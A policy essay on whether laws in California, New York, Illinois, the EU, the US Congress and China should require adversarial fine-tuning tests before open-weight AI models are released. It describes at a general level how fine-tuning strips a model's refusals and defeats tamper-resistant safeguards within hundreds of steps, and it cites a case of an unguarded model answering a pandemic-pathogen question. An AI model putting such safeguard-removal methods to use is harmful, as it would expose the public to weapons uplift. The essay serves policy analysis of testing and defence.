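SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that a model outputs if people can find it in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". This is a kind of marginal-risk test that compares the model with sources such as websites and books, not with other AI models. OpenAI's argument that rival open-weight models already scored about as well as gpt-oss would therefore not fit the exclusion. OpenAI could still argue that its release did not "materially contribute" to a harm, which is a separate part of the definition.

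#### Models that fall outside the law

The gpt-oss models were probably too small for any of these American rules to apply, including SB 1047 and SB 53. OpenAI spent 2.1 million chip-hours, or about 7.6 billion chip-seconds, on gpt-oss-120b, the model used in the best-known adversarial fine-tuning test. At roughly 10^15 operations per second, close to the peak speed of such a chip in 16-bit arithmetic, that comes to 7.6 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the 10^26 that defines a frontier model.

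In SB 53's findings, California's legislators acknowledge that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be needed.

The timing of a release can create another gap. SB 53 requires a report when a developer deploys a "new" or "substantially modified" model. Suppose a company sells access to a model through its own servers in January and publishes the weights in June. In June the model is neither new nor substantially modified, so the developer could argue that it owes no second report, although the risk has changed a great deal because users can now fine-tune the model freely.

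#### New York

New York's legislature originally passed a bill that was much closer to SB 1047 and contained most of the elements of a release precondition. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as approved in June 2025, banned the deployment of frontier models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). The bill's text also required developers to describe how their testing assessed whether a model could "be modified" in a way that would increase the risk.

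Neither survived the act's amendment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment making those changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original provisions with rules that closely follow SB 53. The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework and a transparency report. Developers can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including for failing to follow their own frameworks.

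The amended act contains one formal condition for release. No large developer may deploy a frontier model in New York "without having a current disclosure statement filed" with the state. This statement gives only the developer's name, addresses, owners and contact details, so a developer could lawfully file it without having tested anything.

#### Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, follows the same approach but adds outside checks, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, which no American law had required before, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

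Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor examines "compliance with the requirements of this Section", chiefly the duties to follow the framework and publish reports, and not whether a particular model is safe to release. The auditor could find that a developer never ran an adversarial fine-tuning test its framework had promised, but would have little basis for objecting if the framework made no such promise. Because the audit is annual, it could also come months after people had downloaded the weights.

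### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate models trained with less computing. By the estimate above, gpt-oss-120b would fall just below the EU threshold, but the EU's count also includes computing used to generate synthetic training data, which might put the model over.

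Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. The article doesn't mention fine-tuning. Adversarial testing often means trying to break a model with prompts, and a provider that did only this could claim to have met the literal requirement.

A provider that publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about its architecture and use, is exempt from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the exemption does not apply, and the provider has the same testing duties as the provider of a closed model.

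People who modify open models rarely take on legal duties by doing so. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model generally becomes a provider only if they use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so a testing rule can realistically apply only to the original developer, as under SB 1047.

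#### The Code of Practice

The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French developer Mistral signed in 2025. Meta, at the time the best-known American developer of open-weight models, refused.

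An appendix to the code's Safety and Security chapter commits signatories to state-of-the-art elicitation. It lists fine-tuning among the techniques, along with scaffolds, tools and extra computing per answer. Signatories' elicitation must at least match what misuse actors could achieve in the scenario under study.

Outsiders can retrain an open-weight model, so the obvious reading of the code's general rule is that a signatory must fine-tune such a model adversarially whenever a relevant attacker could. This is an inference, because the code never sets out an adversarial fine-tuning test as a separate requirement. Which attackers are relevant is also open to dispute.

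The chapter also requires safeguards to withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how the developer releases the model. By most accounts, refusals in an open-weight model would fail this standard. The developer would need other protections, or evidence that the model isn't capable enough to need them.

The code also bars signatories from putting a model on the market unless they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in their assessments. They must send a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office, normally before release, and publish a summary if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The main weakness is that signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk. They do not need the office's approval to release a model.

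#### What the Commission can do

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The Act also lets the Commission demand that a provider withdraw or recall a model.

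A recall could not remove copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. The power is therefore most useful before publication, but the Act does not require providers to get permission before they publish.

### Federal policy in the United States

The federal government first addressed the question in October 2023, when President Joe Biden's executive order required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government and commissioned a study of open weights. NTIA's study, published in July 2024, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

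NIST, the federal standards agency, drafted more practical advice in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), first published in July 2024 and revised in January 2025. The draft, which is not binding, recommends that before deploying a model, developers estimate its potential for misuse and make sure they can manage the risk. The second version added advice on open models and put more weight on marginal risk.

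In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order to establish voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to the news site ArcaMax. The government has disclosed little about how these reviews work, but according to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, they apparently do not cover open-weight models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, also considers the programme voluntary "in name only", because companies that refuse may face export controls or some other intervention. If he is right about the exclusion, an open-weight model gets no government review before release, even when an equally capable closed model does.

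In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments Reuters describes are voluntary, concern how the companies supervise themselves, and do not make any test a condition of publishing weights. The standards could eventually include a test for open-weight releases.

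### Bills before Congress

Several pending bills would go further. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act defines "deploy" to include "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system", according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill would ban deployment unless the developer took part in a Department of Energy testing programme and handed over its weights on request. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. Government testers would use adversarial methods that match or exceed the jailbreaks and exploits they expect from attackers, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. As described there, developers would have to take part in the programme before releasing a model, but not necessarily pass its tests.

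Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as referred to committee. As introduced, it would close the timing gap in SB 53. It defines a "substantial modification" to include "releasing a model weight" where the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had sold access to a model for months would then have to publish a new report, including any assessments made under its framework, when it released the weights.

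The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the deployment of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last about 45 days, and a final order could last 90 days and be renewed. By default, an order would also cover versions that anyone made by fine-tuning, merging or otherwise altering the weights. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted in concert with them. It would probably not bind an unconnected person who had downloaded the weights and fine-tuned them alone.

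Representative Lori Trahan has since put forward a revised version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, both from early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would give the government power to block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act comes closest to a full release precondition because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. This would give the government the final decision, which neither SB 1047 nor the European code did. Whether the approval process included adversarial fine-tuning would depend on the tests the regulator adopted.

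Other lawmakers have different priorities. In September, Senate negotiators worked on a draft that would create a power to block unsafe models, impose a legal duty of care on developers, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced the same month (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*). Any bill that is not law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

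### China

China matters to any rule requiring fine-tuning tests before release because its companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government could stop these companies from releasing weights, by law or by other means, but has not done so. It allowed the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. Webster thinks officials have not yet decided how to balance openness against control. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source and, in the same list of priorities, called for AI to remain secure and controllable. A framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI recommends worst-case fine-tuning tests, but it is voluntary guidance, not government policy.

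China's main regulation on generative AI, from 2023, governs services offered to the public in mainland China. It imposes duties on a company that runs a chatbot there, but does not obviously cover one that only publishes weights. The government's technical standard for these services, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), includes a numerical test. The model, tested without modification, must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it should answer.

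## The case for making the test a condition of release

Supporters of a legal duty argue that a developer cannot take back published weights, so it must gather evidence before release about what a hostile user could do with a retrained copy. OpenAI has shown that a developer can gather such evidence, but most developers don't.

Many of the researchers who make these points do not call for a law. Casper and colleagues, for instance, call for better methods and more open reporting, and leave governance outside the scope of their paper. The case for a law rests on their technical claims and on the further premise that few developers will keep paying for a test that their competitors can skip.

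### Evidence before an irreversible step

A developer that publishes too early cannot correct the mistake, but one that waits too long can still publish after losing some months of benefit.

A simple inequality shows why this favours testing. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, d the probability that the test would detect this, and H the harm that withholding the weights would then avert. Let b be the benefit lost for each month of delay, t the number of months, and c the cost of the test. Leaving false alarms aside, the test is worth running if

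p · d · H > b · t + c

For a closed model, H is only the harm that would occur before the company withdrew it. Open weights can't be withdrawn once people have downloaded them, so even a small p can justify a fairly expensive test. People who accept this reasoning may still disagree about the law if they think p is tiny for current models, d is low, or H falls to zero when a similar model is already free to download.

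A delay need not be permanent. Thinking Machines points out that a model held back today may become less risky as defences improve, and that the developer could then release it. Zhang notes that government bodies already regard restricting the release of frontier weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but have no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it. Making the test a condition of release would give them that mechanism.

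### Testing the model an attacker would run

Casper and colleagues use "tampering" for any modification of a model's weights or internal signals, including fine-tuning. They argue that nobody can fully assess the risks of an open-weight model without testing it under tampering. Developers who skip this testing, they argue, may miss dangerous abilities that appear only after modification. They may also learn to "game evaluations with superficial safeguards", since a thin layer of refusals is enough to improve an unmodified model's scores. A law that required only ordinary safety tests could make this gaming worse by giving developers a legal reason to add that layer.

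Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards even when developers try to prevent it. Researchers have designed training methods to make safeguards survive fine-tuning, and some report that theirs withstand thousands of steps. Casper and colleagues find that when other teams attack these methods, even the best last only several hundred steps. An attack of thousands of steps may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

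Mark MacCarthy discusses a version of this argument in Tech Policy Press. Andrew Yoon, research director at the non-profit CivAI, asked a Chinese open-weight model without guardrails how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy wants government reviews to cover open-weight models, but he is not persuaded that such cases set them apart from closed models, because fine-tuning and distillation (training a new model on another's outputs) can also remove the safety features of closed models. That is true, but a company can police fine-tuning on its own servers. Yoon's example shows only that the model would answer, not that the answer would have helped anyone.

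### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI

The most developed proposal for such tests comes partly from Z.AI, a company that would have to run them and whose GLM models are among the strongest open-weight models in China. In the November 2026 framework that Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI, Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning necessary because ordinary tests, which only send prompts and read answers, give only a lower bound on how harmful a model's behaviour could be. A simulated attack gives a closer estimate of what someone could extract from the weights.

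Tse and colleagues sort attackers into four tiers by what each could do to a model. Ordinary users do not change the weights, skilled developers can fine-tune or edit a model with public software, and professional teams can retrain all of the weights and build agents with the retrained model. Well-resourced actors can also add their own private data. A company with a closed model can choose which of these people to admit, but publishing the weights gives everyone access at once. Tse and colleagues conclude that capability thresholds may need to be lower for open-weight models, so an ability that is tolerable in a closed model could be too dangerous to publish.

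The test results help place the model in the green zone (full release), the yellow zone (staged or restricted release) or the red zone (suspension). A model is in the green zone only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable both for the model itself and for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned copies. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take further measures. A model enters the red zone when it crosses a "red line" in a field such as biological threats or cyber offence.

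The framework allows full release for models in the green zone, where the risk from maliciously fine-tuned copies is acceptable. A developer can't honestly call that risk acceptable without some evidence about those copies, so the framework makes the test a condition of full release for anyone who follows it. If a released model turns out to belong in the red zone, Tse and colleagues can offer only "ecosystem-level responses", such as stronger defences elsewhere.

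Z.AI's record is mixed. Casper and colleagues found no mention of tampering tests in the company's 2025 technical report for GLM-4.5. With GLM-5.3, in August 2026, the company cited dual-use risks and gave vetted security partners access first. It then opened the model more widely, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues describe this as an example of staged access, but do not say whether the evaluations included adversarial fine-tuning.

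### How many developers run the test

Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the most popular model family from each of the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face, counting only organisations that had released a foundation model in 2025. Six of the ten described some effort to keep unsafe material out of the training data. None mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release, and only OpenAI, with gpt-oss, reported a tampering evaluation. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the survey ends in October 2025 and that a developer may have run a test without reporting it. Several of the models, including DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025, also came out before OpenAI published its testing method.

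Later evidence doesn't suggest that other developers caught up quickly. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss and presented no comparable evaluations. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 model families released from 2025 to April 2026 against four criteria for evaluating open-weight models. One family met all four, and most met none.

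Thinking Machines appears to be the second developer to have reported an adversarial fine-tuning test. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes "refusal-suppressed variants", copies of Inkling and Inkling-Small that the company trained to comply with harmful requests so it could estimate what the models could do without safeguards. The company tested these copies for weapons-related and cyber abilities and found no new uplift and results comparable to those of existing open-weight models. The training removed refusals, but the company describes no attempt to make the models better at dangerous tasks, and its published account contains no scores. It also gave four outside organisations early access, one of which, FAR.AI, looked for dangerous weapons-related and cyber abilities.

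Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, on 10 August 2026. Its card, reproduced on Unsloth's *Muse-Glimmer-30B* page, mentions no adversarial fine-tuning. Meta's internal framework did not require an assessment, because Glimmer is generally less capable than the company's Muse Spark, but Meta made one "as a matter of prudence". It tested Glimmer's knowledge of biology and chemistry on six benchmarks and a further set of tests about obstacles that real attackers face. For cyber and loss-of-control risks, it inferred a rating of "moderate or lower" because the stronger Muse Spark 1.0 had received that rating.

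| Model | Release | Adversarial fine-tuning reported | Main basis for the risk judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | Refusal removal, plus capability training in biology and cybersecurity | Comparison with o3 and with other open-weight models |
| Inkling, Inkling-Small | July 2026 | Refusal removal | Comparison with other open-weight models |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | None mentioned | Benchmarks for biology and chemistry; other ratings inferred from Muse Spark 1.0 |

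Meta's inference is reasonable for the two models as the company trained them. It is less convincing for a modified Glimmer, which could become better than an unmodified Spark at one dangerous task even if it stayed worse at everything else. Such modification requires little hardware. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), published on release day with an example of how to fine-tune the model, gives the practical minimum as one high-end chip to train a small set of added weights and eight to retrain all the weights. In Meta's defence, Tse and colleagues would also ask for only a simplified evaluation of a model well below the frontier.

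#### Who pays for caution

These cases weaken the objection that only a very large company could run the test. Inkling was Thinking Machines' first model. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company previewed Inkling-Small on 15 July and said the weights would follow after testing. It published them on 30 July. But Thinking Machines sells a fine-tuning service, so it already had the tools and staff, and removing refusals is the cheap part of the attack. Nobody has yet shown that a small developer could repeat OpenAI's biology training.

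A developer that tests voluntarily pays for staff and computing time and delays its own launch. It may also have to explain an alarming result in public, which a competitor can avoid by not testing. Casper and colleagues write that private developers have limited incentives to work on robust safeguards. Many companies have published policies that promise specific measures if a model crosses a capability threshold, but Zhang writes that it is unclear whether they would keep these promises under pressure. A legal duty would impose the same expense and delay on every developer it covered, so none of them could gain a few weeks by skipping the test.

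Supporters of open models also have a reason to want the test required. Casper and colleagues argue that keeping the benefits of open weights also depends on managing the risks effectively, because this would help avoid a backlash. One serious incident with an untested model could lead to restrictions on all open models.

### Passing the test as a trigger for release

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (Manhattan Institute, October 2026), by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes using a test to get more open-weight models published. They worry that developers around the world now build on Chinese models by default. American companies publish weights only occasionally, so developers can't plan around the next release. The leading companies don't open even their older models, partly because they fear rivals will distill them.

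Those companies also want Congress to grant them an antitrust exemption so they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. Gupta, Fuller and Speer propose that, in return, a company claiming the exemption would commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. In their summary of the proposal, they do not prescribe adversarial fine-tuning or any other evaluation method.

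A company that is eager to publish has a reason to attack its own model half-heartedly when the test is an ordinary precondition for release. With the trade, a company that wants the antitrust exemption but would rather keep its weights private might prefer to fail. The evaluator would therefore have to resist both pressure to pass models and pressure to fail them. The choice of method would matter a great deal, because if the evaluation covered only the unmodified model, a good refusal rate could commit the company to publishing weights that a hostile user could easily modify for harmful purposes.

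### What a usable rule would have to fix

A rule that developers must fine-tune a model as an attacker would, and may release it only if the results are acceptable, is too vague to enforce. A legislature or regulator would have to settle at least five matters, which existing practice only partly resolves.

#### Which models

Laws usually decide which models to cover by the computing power used to train them, but gpt-oss probably fell below every current threshold. Tse and colleagues propose using ability instead. Models that exceed the best closed models in risky domains would undergo the most intensive evaluation, with outside audits. Those level with the best closed models would undergo standardised tests, and those well below would face few requirements. This would spare most small developers. It would also suit a model like Muse Glimmer, which Meta distilled from a larger one, because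 the computing power used to train it may understate its ability.

A definition relative to the frontier, however, eventually stops covering a given level of dangerous ability as the best models improve, even though that level is no less dangerous than before. A regulator could avoid this by fixing the level in absolute terms. Audits of the most capable closed models could also give it some warning of when open-weight models will reach that level. NTIA recommended in 2024 that the government encourage, and in some cases require, such audits, because closed models' abilities indicate what open-weight models will be able to do later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts closed models' lead at less than a year on prominent benchmarks, so the warning would be short.

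The rule would also have to specify when a test expires. Tse and colleagues want developers to re-test the affected parts after any material change in training, tools or "release mode". Under their proposal, a company that had sold access to a model for months would have to test it again before publishing the weights. California's SB 53 arguably doesn't require this.

#### Which domains

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for biology and cybersecurity, two of the three risk categories it tracks, as METR noted. Thinking Machines covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as cybersecurity. Each domain needs its own data, tests and experts, so a first law would probably cover only a few.

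That list could leave out the best-documented harm so far. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They found no reported tampering evaluations for any of the image and video models they examined. A rule written with bioweapons and language models in mind would not cover image and video generators.

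#### What attacker

It would be easy to write a rule that follows Zhang's advice to fix the attacker's attributes, including money and time, before testing, but choosing the values is harder. OpenAI assumed a seven-figure budget. The same sum buys very different attacks on different models, since one chip is enough for some kinds of fine-tuning on Muse Glimmer, while Inkling's full-precision version needs eight to sixteen top-end chips just to run. Computing also gets cheaper, so a fixed dollar limit would allow for a stronger attacker each year.

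Money only partly describes the effort behind an attack. Casper and colleagues observe that researchers measure this effort in several ways, including training steps, tokens, computing power and human work, and that results can depend heavily on technical settings. A developer could satisfy a badly drafted rule with one weak training run. A better rule might require several runs with different settings and scores at more than one budget, and count the most dangerous result. It would also have to specify whether the model may use a browser or reference documents, because a model that has never learned hazardous biology can still answer questions about it when given a textbook on the subject.

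More demanding tests cost more and may reveal little that cheaper ones miss. According to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), regulators need to know how much information an evaluation must yield to be suitable, and whether a less burdensome one would be equally effective. Researchers would have to document both the burden and the effectiveness of their methods. For adversarial fine-tuning, they could usefully compare refusal removal alone with the full attack. If refusal removal alone revealed nearly all of the danger, a law could require the full attack only for models close to a threshold.

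#### Compared with what

OpenAI considered both a model's absolute risk and its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond models already available. Thinking Machines and Meta relied mostly on marginal risk. If a law used only marginal risk, then once any developer in the world had released a dangerous model, every later model of the same ability would pass. An absolute threshold would avoid this, but it might block a model that added no new risk.

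Comparisons also require common tests. Meta reports that Muse Glimmer, a small model, scored 80.2 per cent on ProtocolQA, for which OpenAI reports a human expert baseline of 54 per cent. These figures would show that the model far surpassed the experts only if both companies had posed and graded the questions in the same way, and Meta's card refers readers to another report for its methods.

#### What result blocks release

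None of the developers has published a score at which it would have withheld a model. Thinking Machines says it plans to publish "stop conditions" later. Tse and colleagues tie the red zone to specific red lines, but they want developers to set thresholds through a holistic judgment of how people will deploy the model, who might attack it, what its weights make possible and how much harm society could absorb. A court would struggle to decide whether a developer had followed this approach, though it may be wise advice for a company's safety committee.

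A numerical limit would be easier to enforce, but the rule would have to account for chance variation in scores. Suppose the limit is 50 per cent on a test of 100 questions and the fine-tuned model answers 45 correctly. The standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, so the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval is about 55 per cent. The model passes if the limit applies to the score but fails if it applies to the upper end. With 1,000 questions and the same percentage score, the upper end falls to about 48 per cent and the model passes either way. Applying the limit to the upper end would therefore reward developers for testing thoroughly, whereas applying it to the score would give them no reason to use more than a few questions.

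The rule must also leave options for a developer whose model fails the test. The developer couldn't fix the problem by training the model to refuse more requests, because the test's fine-tuning would undo that training. It might have to retrain the model from the start on filtered data, which costs far more than the test. Until then, it could offer the restricted kinds of access that Tse and colleagues suggest for the yellow zone.

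## The case against making the test a legal condition

Most opponents of legal limits on open-weight models have argued against bans, export controls or developer liability, and few have discussed a compulsory fine-tuning test. Many of their arguments would also apply to such a test. But several of their objections are mainly to blocking a release, and much less to requiring developers to test a model or publish the results.

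### When a similar model is already free to download

If attackers can already download an equally dangerous model, releasing a new one adds almost no risk. Withholding it would deprive honest users of a useful model while making almost no one safer.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues gave this argument its standard form in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They objected that many warnings showed only that an open model could help with a harmful task, not that it helped more than existing technology such as a search engine. They proposed six steps for assessing any such threat:

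1. Describe the threat, including who would attack whom and how.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist without them.
4. Gather evidence of how much risk open models add.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" judges that open models added little risk by automating the search for software flaws, because other tools already did this and defenders could use the models too. But it finds that open image generators had clearly made it easier to produce fake sexual images of real people. For bioweapons and several other threats, it finds too little research to tell how much risk open models add.

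The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), an American civil-liberties group, took the same approach in advising NTIA on open weights, and warned against broad regulation "based on speculative risks". Companies with closed models use the argument too. According to The Next Web, after the US government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company replied that the capability that prompted the order was widely available from others, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

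A developer can't know that its model adds nothing, though, until it has measured what the model, and ideally its rivals, can do after fine-tuning. So the argument could justify releasing some models after a test, but it doesn't justify skipping the test. Equal scores may also hide a difference in risk. If an existing model needs a rack of expensive chips and the new one runs on a laptop, many more people could misuse the new one.

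#### How small steps add up

If a rule compares each new model with the best one already available, every release raises the baseline for the next. In an invented example, a rule allows a release if the fine-tuned model scores no more than 4 points above the best downloadable model on a 100-point test of dangerous biology. The best score at the start is 30, and experts believe a model scoring 50 would give novices serious help.

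| Release | Best score already available | New model's score | Rise over the previous best | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 34 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 34 | 37 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 37 | 41 | 4 | 11 |
| 4 | 41 | 44 | 3 | 14 |
| 5 | 44 | 48 | 4 | 18 |
| 6 | 48 | 51 | 3 | 21 |

All six models pass, even though the sixth crosses the level that worried the experts. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model added almost nothing. A rule that allowed a rise of at most 10 points over the original 30 would have stopped the third release.

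Kapoor and colleagues' framework doesn't require a moving baseline. Its second step assesses the risk that exists without open models, so an assessor who followed it literally would count all six releases together. The baseline moves when a developer or regulator compares each open model only with the last one.

A fixed baseline also has a drawback, because blocking a domestic 41-point model achieves little if a foreign developer outside the rule's reach publishes one with the same score. A regulator could partly solve this by raising the baseline only for models from developers it doesn't govern. The developers it does govern could then no longer raise the baseline for each other, but they would still follow any rise that began abroad.

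### Answering for other people's changes

Jeremy Howard, who co-wrote an influential early paper on fine-tuning language models, thinks the law should not regulate the publication of weights. In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), he distinguishes "release", which means giving someone the weights and code, from "deployment", which means running a system that uses them. He argues that weights and code can't hurt anyone until somebody connects them to inputs and acts on the outputs. He would therefore regulate deployment, including deployment inside the developer's own company.

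His main example is Qwen 2 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When asked about detention camps in Xinjiang, it called them a lie made up by people with bad intentions. Other developers then fine-tuned it for about 0.03 per cent of the original training time. The new version, called Dolphin, answered that China had detained an estimated one million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims.

When Howard wrote, the sponsor of California's SB 1047 was proposing that the original developer should answer for a fine-tuned copy unless the fine-tuning used more than 25 per cent of the original computing. Dolphin's used less than a hundredth of that share. Alibaba would have been responsible for a model that gave the very answers it had trained Qwen not to give. Howard thought that a rule of this kind, if it covered large models at all, would end their open release, since no developer could promise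 how strangers would change its model. (He later added that, according to a California legislative committee, the drafters had meant their definition of AI to cover systems rather than models.)

A developer can foresee the most common modification, refusal removal, and can carry it out itself, though Howard is right that it can't foresee every modification. His observation that a few hours on a modest computer can completely change a model's behaviour is also the main reason to test a modified copy. A duty to test doesn't have to make developers liable for everything other people do later. A legislature could protect developers that ran the required test honestly from claims over modifications the test didn't cover, which would leave those developers better off than under the proposal Howard attacked.

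Regulating only deployment works best when the deployer is an identifiable institution. Howard mentions predictive policing and Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which a government algorithm wrongly cut people off from social services. A law can make a police force or a ministry test its system and hear appeals. But someone who runs a modified model at home to plan an attack is also a deployer and will ignore the rules.

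His objection is stronger against capability training. Refusal removal mostly exposes abilities that the developer put into the weights. If a tester also adds thousands of expert-written examples and the model then becomes dangerous, some of the danger came from the examples. A law would have to specify how much outside knowledge a tester may supply before the result no longer counts against the developer.

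### Cost, concentration and the campaign of 2026

Howard also pointed out that a law on releases would not hurt companies that publish few or no large models. They would keep selling access to closed models while their open competitors paid for compliance. A test with a large fixed cost would be hardest for small developers to afford, and if some of them stopped publishing, their users would have fewer alternatives to closed models.

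The Center for Democracy & Technology argues that the market for closed models already tends towards concentration, largely because training is expensive, and that small firms depend on free models they can adapt. It also warns of "algorithmic monoculture". If many employers screened applicants with the same model, for instance, an applicant it wrongly rejected might be turned down by all of them.

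This became a political fight in the summer of 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that beat leading closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI on coding tests. Reports followed that the Trump administration might ban Chinese models, though a White House official called the reports "baseless speculation". The newly formed Little Tech Association sent the administration letters from nearly 200 American start-ups asking for targeted safeguards instead of a ban, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. Suhail Doshi, a founder who belongs to the association, predicted that a ban would mean "hundreds of companies that instantly die" and that the survivors would have to pay Anthropic. Senator Cotton's office has cited an estimate that nearly 80 per cent of American start-ups build applications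 on Chinese models.

Larger companies joined in on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend but Anthropic did not. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed.

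The letter's signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace. They argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that flaws are found sooner when many people can examine a model. They oppose prohibition and "premature restrictions", but they don't mention a duty to test. A signatory could regard such a duty as a premature restriction or as compatible with the letter, which praises rigorous evaluation. OpenAI signed the letter a year after running the best-known adversarial fine-tuning test.

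The campaign may have affected testing anyway. MacCarthy thinks it "overshot its mark". Nvidia and the start-ups set out to prevent export controls and similar restrictions, he writes, but their success seems to be part of why the government's voluntary safety reviews apparently leave out open-weight models. Outsiders can't confirm this. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had not published its framework and that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

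Anthropic, the most prominent company missing from the letter, explained its position in July. It opposes a ban on open weights but wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. It doubts that openness will always favour defenders. In biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, using easily available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Anthropic argues that developers should settle such questions by testing models before release. The company sells closed models, so it could gain from anything that slows open ones, although its proposal would cover its own models too.

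Most start-ups that build on open models would not have to run the test themselves. It would hurt them only if it led developers to publish fewer models or publish them later. A legislature could limit that effect by exempting models well below the frontier, and governments could pay for some of the work. The open letter itself calls for public investment in shared evaluation frameworks.

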